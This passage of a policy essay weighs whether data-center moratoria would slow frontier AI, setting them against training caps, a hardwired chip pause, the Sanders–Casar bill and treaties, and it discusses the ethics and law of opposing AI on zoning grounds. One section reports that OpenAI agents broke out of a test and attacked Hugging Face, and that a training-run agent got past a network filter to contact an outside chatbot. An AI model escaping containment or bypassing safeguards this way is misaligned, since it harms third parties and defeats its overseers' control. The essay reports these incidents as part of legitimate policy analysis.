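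Better chips also add compute, at about 40% more per watt each year, and the result depends on where companies install them:

| | No restrictions | 2.3 GW removed | 45% of additions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity at the end of 2027 | 90 GW | 87.7 GW | 78.3 GW |
| Growth in capacity alone | 0.341 | 0.315 (8% less) | 0.202 (41% less) |
| Growth in compute, if only new buildings get the better chips | 0.450 | 0.418 (7% less) | 0.272 (40% less) |
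| Growth in compute, if computing per watt rises 40% across all buildings | 0.677 | 0.652 (4% less) | 0.538 (21% less) |

If companies put better chips only in new buildings, the improvement hardly changes the effect of a restriction, because each blocked building would have held the best chips. If they also replace the chips in their old buildings, the effect falls by half. Most companies will put better chips in new buildings and in some of their old ones. The Sanders bill would probably stop them from replacing chips in old buildings, but local moratoria mostly wouldn't.

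In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a year with 8% less growth delays AI by about a month, and a year with 41% less delays it by about five months. If every data center has better chips, the delays shrink to about two weeks and 2.5 months, respectively. The delays would take time to appear, because algorithms respond to a change in experiment compute over months.

Rystad Energy's more realistic forecast is 170 GW of capacity at the end of 2029, instead of 177 GW, if the pauses last another year. If half of the capacity it expects to open in 2029 and 2030 opens in 2029, its figures imply a starting stock of about 80 GW. Three years of growth would then be about 5% lower, leaving AI about two months behind, or less than one month if old buildings also get better chips.

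Most of the 64 GW is not used for AI, which made up about a quarter of data-center workloads in 2025, according to Nat Purser's essay in Asterisk. Counting only AI capacity changes the result less than one might expect. If AI used 16 GW of the stock and took 20 GW of the additions, losing 2.3 GW of AI capacity would still cut growth by 8%, and losing 45% of the additions would cut it by about 35%.

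The example probably also overstates how much capacity frontier developers would lose, because it assumes they lose the same share as everyone else. When data centers are scarce, owners rent to whoever pays most, so smaller companies and ordinary cloud customers would drop out before OpenAI or Google. But frontier developers can't simply take over most older buildings, which lack the power and liquid cooling that racks of AI chips need.

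### Moving compute from inference to training

A developer short of compute can keep its research at full speed by using less compute to serve customers. Suppose a company planned to have 100 units of compute at the end of 2027, 60 for research and 40 for inference. In the 2.3 GW case it has 97.4 units. It can keep research at 60 by cutting inference to 37.4, 6.5% less than planned.

Protecting research is harder in the 45% case. The company has 87 units, so keeping research at 60 leaves 27 for inference, a third less than planned and slightly less than it had a year earlier. But more people want to use its models, and each user asks for more. The company could raise prices, limit usage or push customers toward smaller models, but each of these would help competitors with spare compute. Inference revenue also pays for the next data center, so a company that protected research for several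 years would have less to spend on research later.

A company can also make its final training run larger by taking compute from its own experiments. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that this would let developers keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years, even if their total compute grew more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one of their calculations that training takes a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. In that case, fivefold yearly growth could continue for about 1.4 years with no new compute, which is consistent with Epoch's estimate. By late 2026 developers may already have moved some of their experimental compute to training.

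Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so cutting experiments would slow that progress. The first large model released after a moratorium could be about as good as it would have been without one, and later models could be worse. Someone who judged the moratorium by that first release would conclude that it had failed.

### Getting more from existing models

Developers can also get better results from an existing model without training a new one. Most AI agents consist of a model inside a harness, ordinary software that lets it run programs, edit files and see the results. The same model can score very differently on programming tests depending on its harness. Developers also write instructions for particular kinds of work and search for the prompts that produce the best answers. This work takes some compute for testing, but far less than training a frontier model.

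Another way to get more from a model is to have it attempt a problem several times and check each answer. If a model solves a type of programming problem half the time and an automatic test can identify working solutions, two independent attempts raise its success rate to 75% and three raise it to 87.5%, using at most two and three times the compute. Under a moratorium, that extra compute would come from inference capacity that a developer might already be cutting to protect its research. The method also works only where a reliable check exists, as it does for computer code and formal mathematics but not for most business decisions.

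Researchers can make training more efficient when hardware is limited. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses DeepSeek-V3 as an example. US export controls limited the chips that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, could buy. V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek saved compute partly by activating only some parts of the model for each word and by doing some calculations at lower precision.

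DeepSeek's result doesn't show that algorithms can replace compute. The 2.8 million hours leave out the experiments that led to the design, which at most developers use more compute than the final run. Epoch AI also found that the innovations most important to DeepSeek work best at large scale, so a company with little compute might not discover them, and one with more compute could copy them and gain more. A construction moratorium would give every American developer a stronger reason to look for savings like DeepSeek's, and each would still have far more chips for that search than DeepSeek had.

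## Whether a data-center pause would reduce AI risk, compared with other limits

Slowing frontier AI makes people safer only if they use the extra time well and the slowdown doesn't create new dangers. The delay could be a few weeks or months under restrictions like those of 2026, or several years under an early nationwide freeze on compute. A few weeks can't do much good or harm, so most arguments for and against delay concern longer delays.

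### What people could do with the time

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes the basic case for delay in an essay on slowing AI. Companies build more capable systems in stages, and at each stage researchers need enough time to learn how to keep the next systems under human control. If they don't get it, humanity could go extinct. Carlsmith thinks that people who admit this could realistically happen, and still oppose slowing down, have in effect accepted that humanity would die in that case.

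The main use of a delay would be alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of this work, because human researchers are few and slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a global halt, doubt that people can solve the problem at today's level of intelligence. They would use the time to enhance human intelligence, which Carlsmith thinks would probably take more than a decade. Governments could also use a delay to set up agencies that approve new models.

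Delay would also postpone the benefits of safe superintelligence, which might include curing diseases and preventing other disasters. Carlsmith assumes that about 0.75% of people die each year and that catastrophes unrelated to AI have a 0.1% yearly chance of ending civilization. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, a year's delay would need to lower the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight future generations get. The two-month delay implied by Rystad Energy's forecast would need to lower it by 0.02 to 0.17 points. Nobody can measure how much a month of research lowers the risk, but the required reduction is small for anyone who thinks the risk is large.

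Considering only people alive now, the philosopher Nick Bostrom favors a pause of at most a few years, once companies have the most advanced systems they can make safe. A moratorium in 2027 looks too early by that standard. But a construction ban takes a year or more to reduce companies' compute, so it would have to begin well before the dangerous period.

### Whether anyone would use it

A moratorium doesn't oblige anyone to do safety research. At a company short of compute, safety researchers would compete for it with paying customers and the team building the next model. This matters more if AI systems do the alignment research, because they need a lot of compute. Carlsmith says any pause has to leave them enough. None of the eight conditions for ending the Sanders moratorium reserves compute for safety work.

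The best reply is that the bill's first condition, federal approval of AI products before release, would give companies a reason to do the research, since they would need evidence of safety to sell those products. This works only if Congress passes that law. Local moratoria have no such condition, and counties usually spend a year-long pause writing rules on noise and setbacks.

A delay could also move decisions about the most dangerous systems past January 2029, when Trump leaves office. AI-risk advocates who consider him hostile to regulation might therefore value a delay of even a few months, though they don't know who will replace him.

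### A sudden jump when building resumes

Algorithms and chips would keep improving during a construction freeze. When the freeze ended, companies could combine these improvements with a rush of new data centers. The public might then face one large jump in capability rather than a series of smaller ones, and have less time to adapt.

The record for computing capacity at a single site has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. After a two-year pause, companies would need an immediate 11-fold increase to return to that trend. They couldn't do that, because data centers take years to build and chipmakers would have cut production when orders fell. If construction resumed at its old pace, capacity would grow from where it had stopped, with no jump. The likely result is a partial catch-up, because developers would use the freeze to buy land, sign power contracts and prepare permit applications.

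A pause on training could lead to a bigger jump in AI capabilities than a pause on construction. The AI Futures Project has proposed a plan in which the United States and China stop advancing their models in 2035, at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that both countries' compute would keep growing during such a pause, so each year a country that cheated could surpass the paused models more quickly. If a secret project would need 12 months to do this at the start of the pause, it would need only three once the country's compute had quadrupled, and the other country would have far less time to notice and respond.

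A limit on new data centers would slow the growth of computing power but let companies keep training and releasing models on the compute they have, so people would see algorithms improve gradually. The objection that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities is therefore weaker against a data-center moratorium than against a ban on training. The two measures would work better together than either would alone.

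### China and the American lead

The United States has a large lead over China in compute. According to Lacalle, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, or roughly seven to one. The 2025 figures for advanced AI clusters are about three-quarters and 14%, or about five to one. The sources count different things, so the difference between these ratios may not mean the US lead has widened. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, told Nautilus (*There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*) that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI alone.

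Lacalle argues that the lead matters less than the rate at which each country adds compute. China's industry ministry reports that the country's AI computing capacity grew 146% in a year. If American compute stopped growing and China's kept up that rate, China would catch up in about 2.2 years. China would probably take longer, because its factories make very few advanced AI chips and the ministry may count older hardware. To keep up that rate, China would need to buy or rent many more foreign chips, which the Sanders bill's export clause would try to prevent. A moratorium without export controls would be riskier.

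Developers who are behind can also catch up by improving their algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years if the leader stopped development. But a data-center moratorium wouldn't stop American companies from improving their algorithms, so this is mainly a problem for a full pause on AI development.

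A smaller lead still hurts safety because it gives a developer less room to slow down at a dangerous moment without losing first place. Carlsmith calls slowing down in this way "burning a lead". A moratorium uses up some of that lead in advance. Its supporters can reply that companies in a race may never choose to slow down. Carlsmith also thinks AI-safety advocates have been too quick to dismiss the danger of an authoritarian government gaining permanent dominance through AI.

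### Whether a freeze could lead to an agreement

Carlsmith argues that if racing to build superintelligence is dangerous enough, a country may hold back when its rival does, though many people assume it would race either way. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if the country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

To see what follows, give each surviving world a value (these values are invented): 100 if your country leads it, 40 if the rival does and 70 if they share power. If both rush, assume each has an even chance of being first. Multiplying each value by the chance of survival gives your country's expected result:

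| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Your country goes slowly | 63 | 16 |
| Your country rushes | 50 | 33 |

A country does better by going slowly if its rival does, and by rushing if its rival rushes. Each side's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, so visible restraint by one could persuade the other to slow down. This reasoning fails if either government doesn't believe in the extinction risk, because that government might rush regardless.

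Other countries can see whether a country has stopped building data centers. Epoch AI estimates data-center capacity from satellite images and permits, without anyone's cooperation. But the images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so during a construction freeze other countries could confirm only that total capacity isn't growing.

A data-center pause would also send China an ambiguous signal. If Americans froze construction because of electricity bills, the Chinese government could reasonably expect the freeze to end when bills fell. A law that gave loss of control of AI as its reason would be clearer. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher, told Nautilus that an American pause might encourage China to consider one. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a LessWrong explainer, takes the opposite view,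 that slowing down alone doesn't work and the two countries need ways to check on each other.

### Whether AI safety becomes one party's cause

Some AI-risk advocates worry that a moratorium led by Sanders will make Republicans see all AI regulation as left-wing environmentalism, which could make it harder to pass laws aimed at dangerous models. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge raised the same concern about the bill's long list of conditions.

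The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reports that in September Trump said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against "AI and Data Centers". His statement grouped two different movements together. The conservative Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* attacks the Sanders bill and proposals for an AI treaty together.

The public hasn't divided along party lines so far. An AP-NORC poll from early October, quoted by josefely, found that 64% of Americans, including a majority in each party, think AI is developing too fast. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes anger about data centers merging with fear of uncontrolled AI after the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the same period, Soares appeared on Tucker Carlson's show and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on Joe Rogan's. Both hosts have large conservative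 audiences. Republican governors in Texas and New Hampshire had also backed some kind of pause.

The backlash seems more likely to hurt a national bill than local moratoria, which conservative counties also pass. Even Hawley's support for a national moratorium depends on electricity rates.

### How the other limits compare

AI-risk advocates have several ways to slow AI besides a data-center pause. A useful limit has to restrict frontier training, allow outsiders to check compliance, be hard to evade and have some chance of being adopted.

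| Limit | Reaches frontier training? | Can outsiders check it? | Main ways round it | Prospects before 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center moratorium | Only by limiting future compute | Yes, from images and permits | Other sites, better chips and algorithms | Many local ones in force; national very unlikely |
| Cap on training runs | Yes, above the cap | Only with access to data centers or their records | Smaller runs plus more inference | Unlikely |
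| Hardwired pause | Yes | Chip factories easily, existing chips with difficulty | Hidden chips, better algorithms | Very unlikely |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Yes | Through a new federal agency | Training abroad, disputes over definitions | Very unlikely |
| International treaty | Yes, in countries that join | With inspections | Secret projects, withdrawal | Very unlikely |
| Laboratories' own pauses | Yes, at once | Hardly, without outside evaluators | The company resumes | Already happening, for weeks at a time |

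### Caps on training runs

A cap would forbid any training run that used more than a set amount of computation. Existing laws attach milder consequences to such thresholds. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. The final training run of a recent frontier model uses about ten times that much computation.

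*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold counts training and none creates duties for inference. A developer can train a smaller model and let it reason longer or attempt each problem many times. The paper suggests that a model trained with 10^24 operations could in this way reach a capability that would otherwise need 10^26. Developers can also fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones or expand a model they already have.

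A data-center moratorium covers this gap, because the extra inference also needs compute. But it treats all AI computing alike, while a cap does not affect hospitals and small companies. To enforce a cap, a regulator would also need access to companies' records or equipment to know what the chips are doing. Congress has passed no such cap, and the industry would probably resist it as strongly as a moratorium. A cap also would not stop the construction that local opponents of data centers object to.

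### The hardwired pause

Krueger and his co-authors proposed a "hardwired" pause in early October 2026, in which governments would stop factories from making chips that can train frontier models. They would allow only inference chips, which run approved models and lack operations that training needs. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen, describes an extreme version with one model's weights built into the chip. Governments would phase out existing chips as the new ones arrived. The pause could last ten years or more, and people could keep using the models they already had.

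The plan depends on how few companies can make AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced machines for printing them, and it relies on a single German company, Zeiss, for the machines' mirrors. Each machine travels on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Monitoring new production would therefore be much easier than finding existing chips, though chips are expensive enough that companies keep purchase and tax records for them.

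Krueger says that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to roughly 11 million Blackwell chips, so the remaining 0.1% would be equivalent to about 11,000. Fithian estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. With 11,000, the same training would take three to five years, assuming someone could gather all the hidden chips in one place.

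Better algorithms would shorten that time. If the compute needed to match Astra kept halving every eight months, then after about two years the hidden chips could train an equal model in four to six months. That model would only match the frozen frontier, and research would probably slow during the pause, but the margin would keep shrinking over ten years. Mint's article acknowledges this problem and also warns that countries may lack the patience to cooperate for so long, that a pause needs a thorough count of existing chips, and that the owners of approved models could become privileged monopolists.

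The hardwired pause would restrict frontier training much more directly than a data-center moratorium would, and companies would find it harder to evade by moving. It is also much harder to adopt, because the version in the paper needs both the United States and China to want it. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part. Voters who dislike data centers might not like the plan either, since companies could keep building them and fill them with inference-only chips.

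### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and presented the bill on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve, a "corporate death penalty." These penalties are far harsher than anything in the data-center bill, which sets no fines.

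*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might decide that the best existing models already qualify, since "a broad range" doesn't mean every kind of work. The sponsors' press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it more narrowly, as AI that exceeds humans in most domains.

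The bill would also immediately halt work on AI that can replace people in developing new AI. A data-center moratorium can't do that, and companies short of compute might rely more on automated research to get the most from their hardware. The bill would apply only in the United States, although it directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls.

Some employees of AI companies support Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. The bill's chances are still poor because, like the data-center bills, it will expire in January, and a new version would face the same filibuster and veto. A bipartisan bill from the same month, the Stop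 Rogue AI Act, calls only for voluntary standards on the use of AI agents, according to Common Dreams.

### An international treaty

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a strict agreement under which countries would ban training runs above a threshold, move large groups of chips into monitored data centers, track chip production and restrict research that improves general AI capabilities. Inference on existing models could continue. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, favors a worldwide halt and argues that monitoring a small number of key suppliers would be enough to prevent secret production of new chips.

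A treaty is the only measure here that fully answers the objection about China. Free Beacon objects that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because four countries have acquired them in addition to the original five. That may be a good result for nuclear weapons over more than half a century, but if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could destroy humanity, even one failure would be too many. An AI treaty would need a much stricter system than the nuclear one, though training a frontier model takes far more visible equipment than most secret projects.

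Carlsmith's main worry is algorithmic research, which needs no large buildings. He doubts that the United States could verify that China wasn't doing it in secret, and he fears that the surveillance needed to verify this would itself be dangerous. Ending the pause safely is also a problem, because each country would have to show inspectors that its next model was safe, and the inspectors might pass its secrets to the other side. He still thinks a large group of countries could probably prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling compute.

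A data-center moratorium is much weaker than a treaty but could help one, because a government that had stopped adding compute would have less of it to count and monitor.

### What stopped training in 2026

AI companies themselves stopped some frontier training in 2026, for reasons other than a lack of data centers. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July, the company deactivated and encrypted one of the models involved, an internal prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on models it planned to release. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that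 the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI had resumed training by mid-September. Later that month, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in September 2026.

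These pauses affected frontier training immediately and needed no vote, but the companies decided when to start and end them. Outsiders knew about them mainly from company statements. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI agreed to do the same. This would make future pauses easier to check. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, suspects the largest companies want regulation they can control, to keep out competitors. Sanders's office said none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to match their promises.

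The summer pauses probably didn't slow AI much, because they lasted only weeks and covered only some training. OpenAI's pause on reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, which is about the delay the worked example gives for losing 2.3 GW of data centers if companies upgrade the chips in all their buildings. But the companies paused when researchers had just found a specific danger. A general pause in developing new models might also cost the companies little, since they could keep serving customers with existing models. Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that such a pause could slow growth, but not by much.

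The federal government has also acted on models directly. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two powerful new models for foreigners, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order needed no new law because it used existing export-control powers. It blocked use of the two models but didn't stop Anthropic from training others, and it depended on an administration willing to issue it.

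### Whether a moratorium builds support for stronger limits

Campaigns against data centers have given AI-risk advocates a much larger audience. Sun says that until 2026 many people on the left distrusted AI-safety advocates because they saw them as part of the same Silicon Valley world as the AI companies, and she credits Sanders with persuading them that the risk was real. Her account also suggests that the Hugging Face attack did more than the campaigns to make AI safety seem urgent. Days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, a published letter from more than 1,200 employees of AI companies called for the ability to slow frontier AI.

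Many supporters of a pause want to use it to get better terms for building. In *The Data Center Pause We Need* (2026), the economist Jared Bernstein and Ron Bloom, a former Obama administration official, propose using it to negotiate agreements between developers, unions and communities, so that AI can grow as a productive industry. The National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense*, which also favors a pause, cites a New York Times report that some of November's winners, including Hinojosa, want data centers to benefit their communities and don't want to stop them entirely. They will probably approve the buildings if they get those benefits.

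Some on the left oppose data-center moratoria. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* argues that they would probably worsen the concentration of wealth they are supposed to prevent, and that democratic oversight of AI is the harder and more important task. Owners of existing data centers would indeed gain, because a moratorium would make computing capacity scarcer.

A moratorium therefore seems more likely to build support for stronger limits if its supporters pursue those limits at the same time. Once a state has settled its terms for data centers, AI-risk advocates would have to start over in persuading voters who cared mainly about utility bills or land. When the sponsors reintroduce their legislation in 2027, the number of members who support the data-center moratorium but not the superintelligence ban will show how much of this support carries over.

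## Whether it is honest and legitimate to fight AI risk with zoning and environmental arguments

AI-risk advocates who want stronger limits as well as a moratorium have to decide how openly to connect the two. They have a reason to keep quiet about AI at a county hearing, because the board can refuse a data center over noise or water but probably not over superintelligence. Whether an advocate who talks only about water is being dishonest depends on what she says and what her listeners take her to mean.

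### An AI-risk advocate at a county hearing

Suppose a county board is deciding whether to allow a 300 MW data center. Most people in the room worry about noise, wells and farmland. Ruth, who also lives in the county, has come because she fears that AI companies will lose control of their systems.

Ruth can sign her neighbors' petition and later vote for a commissioner who promised to refuse the permit. She makes no claim about her reasons, so she misleads no one. People who vote the same way often have very different reasons, and the result still counts.

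Someone who opposes a data center because of AI risk can make a true argument that is not her main reason. If the site will be cooled entirely by evaporation, she can tell the board that it will use about 10 million liters of water a day, the amount 33,000 people use at home. The figure is as accurate coming from her as from a farmer, though she would oppose the site even if it used no water.

Ruth could also repeat a claim she thinks is false. Someone has told the crowd that every chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water. Ruth knows this is wrong, but she says it too because it got applause. She is lying, though many people repeat such claims in good faith. Bateman and Masley (2026), in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, discuss a bestselling book that overstated AI's water use a thousandfold, and its readers had no obvious reason to doubt it.

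One county's refusal would do very little to prevent a catastrophe, so even someone who judges actions by their results has little reason to excuse the lie. Andy Masley, a writer who worries about AI risk and also corrects exaggerated claims about data centers, cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a year-long statewide ban would delay AI by 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked sites elsewhere. The compute model behind the 2027 example gives a longer delay, about four days for a 300 MW site that nobody replaced. By either estimate, Ruth would be giving up her neighbors' trust for a very short delay.

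Given these numbers, she also can't honestly tell the board that refusing this permit will keep the world safe from AI, though she can say that she fears the technology and wants the county to take no part in it.

The true argument about water is harder to judge. In her introduction to Baiasu and Loriaux's *Sincerity in Politics and International Relations*, Sylvie Loriaux separates sincerity, which means believing what one says, from candor, which means saying everything one thinks. Ruth can be sincere about water without being candid about AI. But Loriaux also counts it as untruthful to hide some of the facts to control what others believe. Ruth's silence becomes misleading when people rely on what they believe her motive is. If she says "I'm only here about my well", she lies about her motive, even if all her figures are right. If her neighbors ask her to negotiate with the developer,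 they need to know that no cooling system would satisfy her.

### Public reason and the duty to be sincere

Political philosophers have asked what reasons people owe one another when they use state power. One answer is public reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* defines as the requirement that the rules of common life be justifiable or acceptable to everyone they govern. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, John Rawls (1997) holds that people use political power properly only if they sincerely believe their reasons are sufficient and reasonably think other citizens could accept them.

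Rawls applies this requirement mainly to officials and candidates, and only on constitutional questions and matters of basic justice. Ruth is a private citizen and a data-center permit is an ordinary decision, so she would not break his rules by talking only about water. He also gives her no reason to hide her fear of AI. He wants to keep a "comprehensive doctrine", such as a religion or a complete moral philosophy, from deciding political questions on its own. The claim that a technology might kill people doesn't depend on such a doctrine, because people of any faith can examine the evidence and nearly all of them want to live. An advocate who relied on a contested moral view, such as the overriding importance of people in the distant future, would come closer to what Rawls has in mind, but he would still let her mention it as long as she eventually also gave reasons that others could share.

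Rawls also lets people argue from beliefs they don't hold, provided the arguments are "sincere and not manipulative". Ruth may not care whether farmland stays in the same families, but when she talks to a farmer who does, she can say that the project threatens this. She would have to explain what she was doing and say that she doesn't share the belief.

The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman applies a stricter standard to judges, arguing in *Judicial Sincerity* (2008) that they must not make statements they know to be false or seriously misleading. According to the profile *Micah J. Schwartzman*, he considers sincerity, candor and truthfulness crucial to the integrity of politics as well as law. A board deciding one company's permit acts much like a court, so by the standard for judges the commissioners owe more honesty than Ruth does. If one of them votes no out of concern about superintelligence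 but writes "noise" in the official findings, the developer cannot answer the real objection.

The philosopher Jonathan Quong would also hold ordinary speakers to a test of sincerity, which Enrico Zoffoli explains in a chapter of Baiasu and Loriaux's collection. At the hearing, the test allows Ruth to support refusing the permit only if she reasonably believes three things: that she is justified in supporting refusal, that the farmer beside her is too, and that the farmer is justified in accepting the argument she gives him. The last condition concerns the argument's strength as well as its truth. If Ruth thinks dry cooling would solve the water problem, she would mislead the farmer by offering water as a reason to refuse the whole project rather than to require dry cooling.

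### Whether insincere but sound reasons are enough

Other philosophers think a decision can be justified even if the people who argued for it had a different motive. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier hold that every citizen needs a conclusive reason to accept a law, but that the reasons can differ. On their view, a farmer who cares about wells and an advocate who cares about AI can both have good reasons to refuse the same data center.

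Insincerity can improve a debate. Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* describes what Jon Elster calls the "civilizing force of hypocrisy", in which selfish speakers have to present their demands in terms of the common good, and this limits what they can ask for. A homeowner who cares only about the price of his house has to show the board that the turbines would break the county's noise limit. The board learns something useful from him, and it can check his figures without knowing his motives.

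In the draft paper *Motive Matters* (2014), Neblo argues that this excuses too many people. Reasonable arguments exist on both sides of nearly every issue, so anyone can find a respectable one for a position held on other grounds. His example is a farmer who opposes federal programs on the grounds that the government shouldn't manage the economy, but supports the ethanol subsidies he receives on the grounds that the environment is too important to leave to markets. Each person gains by hiding their real reasons while others are honest about theirs, much as a tax cheat gains from other people's taxes. Neblo therefore wants people to ask whether they would reach the same conclusion without the reason they are withholding. He has religious and moral worldviews in mind, but the question applies to AI risk too. Ruth's objection isn't really about water if she would accept the same building for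 storing bank records.

Zoffoli agrees that sincerity is desirable but doubts it can be a strict requirement. To apply Quong's test, people have to decide which beliefs others are justified in holding, and they disagree about that as deeply as about politics.

Zoffoli's argument is stronger on the county's decision, because the board can act on an accurate water figure no matter who supplies it. Neblo's worry applies more to what happens afterward. In Tucson, for example, Project Blue's opponents kept fighting it over electricity after the developer had cut its water use, though they may well have cared about both. But if developers expect that no concession will satisfy the people who ask for it, they have less reason to offer one, and the neighbors who cared only about water lose the most.

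### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar kind of alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), an article that drew on his years in federal regulatory agencies. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and this gave politicians a respectable reason for the laws. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws closed the legal shops for the day, and the two groups never had to meet.

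Companies that already own sites are the nearest thing to bootleggers in the data-center fight. A moratorium lets them charge higher rents, and they can leave the public argument to residents and environmental groups. AI-risk advocates don't profit this way, but at a county hearing they too depend on an argument that others make best. The roles are partly reversed there, because a zoning decision can properly rest on a homeowner's interest in a quiet street but not on a moral argument about humanity's future.

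Alliances like this can go wrong when lawmakers write the details. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler describe how environmental groups and producers of high-sulfur coal both backed rules that in effect required new power plants to install scrubbers, devices that remove sulfur from smoke, even if they burned cleaner coal. The producers kept their customers, and utilities paid far more than they would have by changing fuel. Owners of existing data centers would similarly prefer a moratorium that lets them keep installing better chips. An advocate who wants to slow AI needs one that also stops those upgrades, so she has to check what the ordinance covers as well as whether it has the votes to pass.

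### What courts do about pretext

Zoning law gives a county board little scope to consider Ruth's real reason, the risk of losing control over AI. States let counties regulate land to protect public health, safety and welfare, and a board deciding a special-use permit has to apply the standards in its code, such as noise, traffic and the capacity of local utilities. A court would probably overturn a refusal that cited loss of control, because no ordinary zoning code lists that danger and it doesn't come from the particular site.

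Ruth's motives hardly matter legally. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads paid for a publicity campaign against truckers and made it look like the work of independent groups. The Supreme Court held that the railroads had not broken antitrust law by trying to influence legislation, even though they used deception. Speakers at public hearings have similar protection, so their honesty is mostly a matter of conscience.

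Officials' motives matter more, though courts are usually reluctant to examine them. In 1976, California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Utilities argued that the law was really about radiation safety, which only the federal government may regulate. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted California's explanation that unsolved waste disposal could make the plants too expensive, and declined to look for the legislature's true motive. A state that froze data centers over electricity prices could cite this case if a developer claimed that legislators really feared AI. The case would matter most if Congress reserved AI safety regulation to the federal government.

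Judges do look further in some cases:

- **Unequal treatment.** In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), a Texas city had refused a permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities. The Supreme Court rejected the city's stated reasons because it didn't require the same permit for nursing homes or apartment houses. A county that refuses a data center over water and then approves a thirstier bottling plant would invite a similar comparison, though the *Cleburne* court was dealing with prejudice against a vulnerable group.
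- **Forbidden reasons.** Federal law bars local governments from refusing a cell tower because of radio emissions that meet federal limits. Opponents often talk about property values instead. In 2003 a federal court in California held that a city couldn't rely on falling property values if the supposed cause was buyers' fear of the emissions.

The AI Now Institute advises towns that can't ban data centers outright to adopt plans for water, energy, heat and public health, and to reject applications that don't comply. The approach is sound if the limits protect something and apply to every large user. If a town sets a limit that no data center can meet and exempts factories, a judge may well treat the limit as a ban.

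Secrecy could therefore hurt Ruth's neighbors. If commissioners privately shared her fear of AI and their emails came out in a lawsuit, the developer could use the emails to attack a refusal that rested on good evidence about noise. It would be safer for Ruth to state that fear openly and for the board to say in its findings that it gave it no weight.

### Whether a county may set the pace of a national technology

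Residents have a strong claim to decide what happens on their own land. They live with the noise and the power lines, while most of the people who use the AI live elsewhere. A county that refuses a data center also doesn't stop other places from allowing one.

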